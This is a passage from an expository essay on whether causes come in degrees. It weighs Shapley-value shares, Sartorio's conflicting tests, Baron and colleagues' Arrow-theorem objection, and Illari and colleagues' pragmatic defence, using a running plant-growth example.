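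This is a good reply to the objection, but it works because we can count the gallons. We can also count the apples in another of his examples, in which two people pick 600 and 400 of the 1,000 they need. Sober could accept both examples. Demirtas also compares a driver's slightly poor eyesight with a heavy rainstorm as causes of an accident. The two causes have no common unit, so he suggests comparing how much each raises the probability of an accident. That might show which cause was more important, but it wouldn't divide the accident into parts.

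Sartorio argues that degrees of causation are an illusion, because two plausible tests can give conflicting results. One measures how close a cause comes to being sufficient, and the other how close it comes to being necessary. The plant table with the lamp added has a similar problem, because the ranking of G and fertilizer depends on whether we add factors or remove them. Demirtas answers that moral theories also conflict over which actions are right, and we don't conclude that moral rightness is an illusion. That seems fair, but someone who accepts degrees of causation still has to show that Shapley shares measure them, just as someone who believes in moral rightness has to work out which moral theory is true.

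Baron and colleagues (*Philosophers' Imprint*, December 2025) think we don't need degrees of causation. Suppose one company director loses a million dollars through mild negligence, and another loses a hundred thousand through gross negligence. We can compare the losses or the negligence, whichever matters for our purpose, without deciding who was more of a cause of the company's bankruptcy. For the plant, this means reporting that G adds 2 units alone and 12 with fertilizer. If a firm divides a bonus using the Shapley value, it can defend the rule without claiming that the shares measure causation.

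They also argue that no single ranking could combine all the ways in which one cause can matter more than another. Their argument uses a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about combining voters' preferences, which shows that no method can turn every possible set of rankings into one overall ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. For example, an option ahead on every ranking must stay ahead overall, and no single ranking may always decide the result.

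This argument doesn't apply to the Shapley value, at least for the plant. Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only the order in which each test ranks the causes. The Shapley value averages amounts, which is possible because every amount is in units of height. With the lamp, it assigns 9 units to G and 8 to fertilizer, which is a coherent ranking.

We still have to decide how much weight to give each comparison. If we gave three quarters of the weight to adding each factor alone and one quarter to removing it from the finished plant, fertilizer would get 5.5 and G would get 5. When the kinds of contribution have no common unit, like the hours, words and ideas that go into a paper, we can't average them until we decide, for example, how many words count as much as an hour.

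Illari and colleagues defend degrees of causation for single events because people reason with them and find them useful, but take no position on whether the degrees are part of the world. Baron and colleagues had suggested that people who give a cause a middling rating may just be unsure whether it was a cause. Illari and colleagues reply that in one of the studies Baron and colleagues cite, participants were sometimes completely confident that something was a weak cause.

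Illari and colleagues argue that degrees of causation are useful because scientists often have too many causes to consider. One map of the causes of obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links between them. A list of everything that contributed would be little help to someone who needs to know where to start. They don't think the degrees have to be unique. Nutrition researchers, for example, score diet quality in different ways but still agree that a poor diet causes chronic disease.

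If they are right, 5 units can be a useful figure for G's part of the interaction, and so can the figures that other rules give. We would then choose between them based on our purpose. Illari and colleagues describe two uses, which are selecting which causes to mention and deciding where to intervene. A rough ranking is often enough for the first. For the second, a person with diabetes whose blood glucose fell too low after exercise and a dose of insulin needs to know what would have happened with less exercise or less insulin, and they couldn't work that out from half of the interaction between the two.
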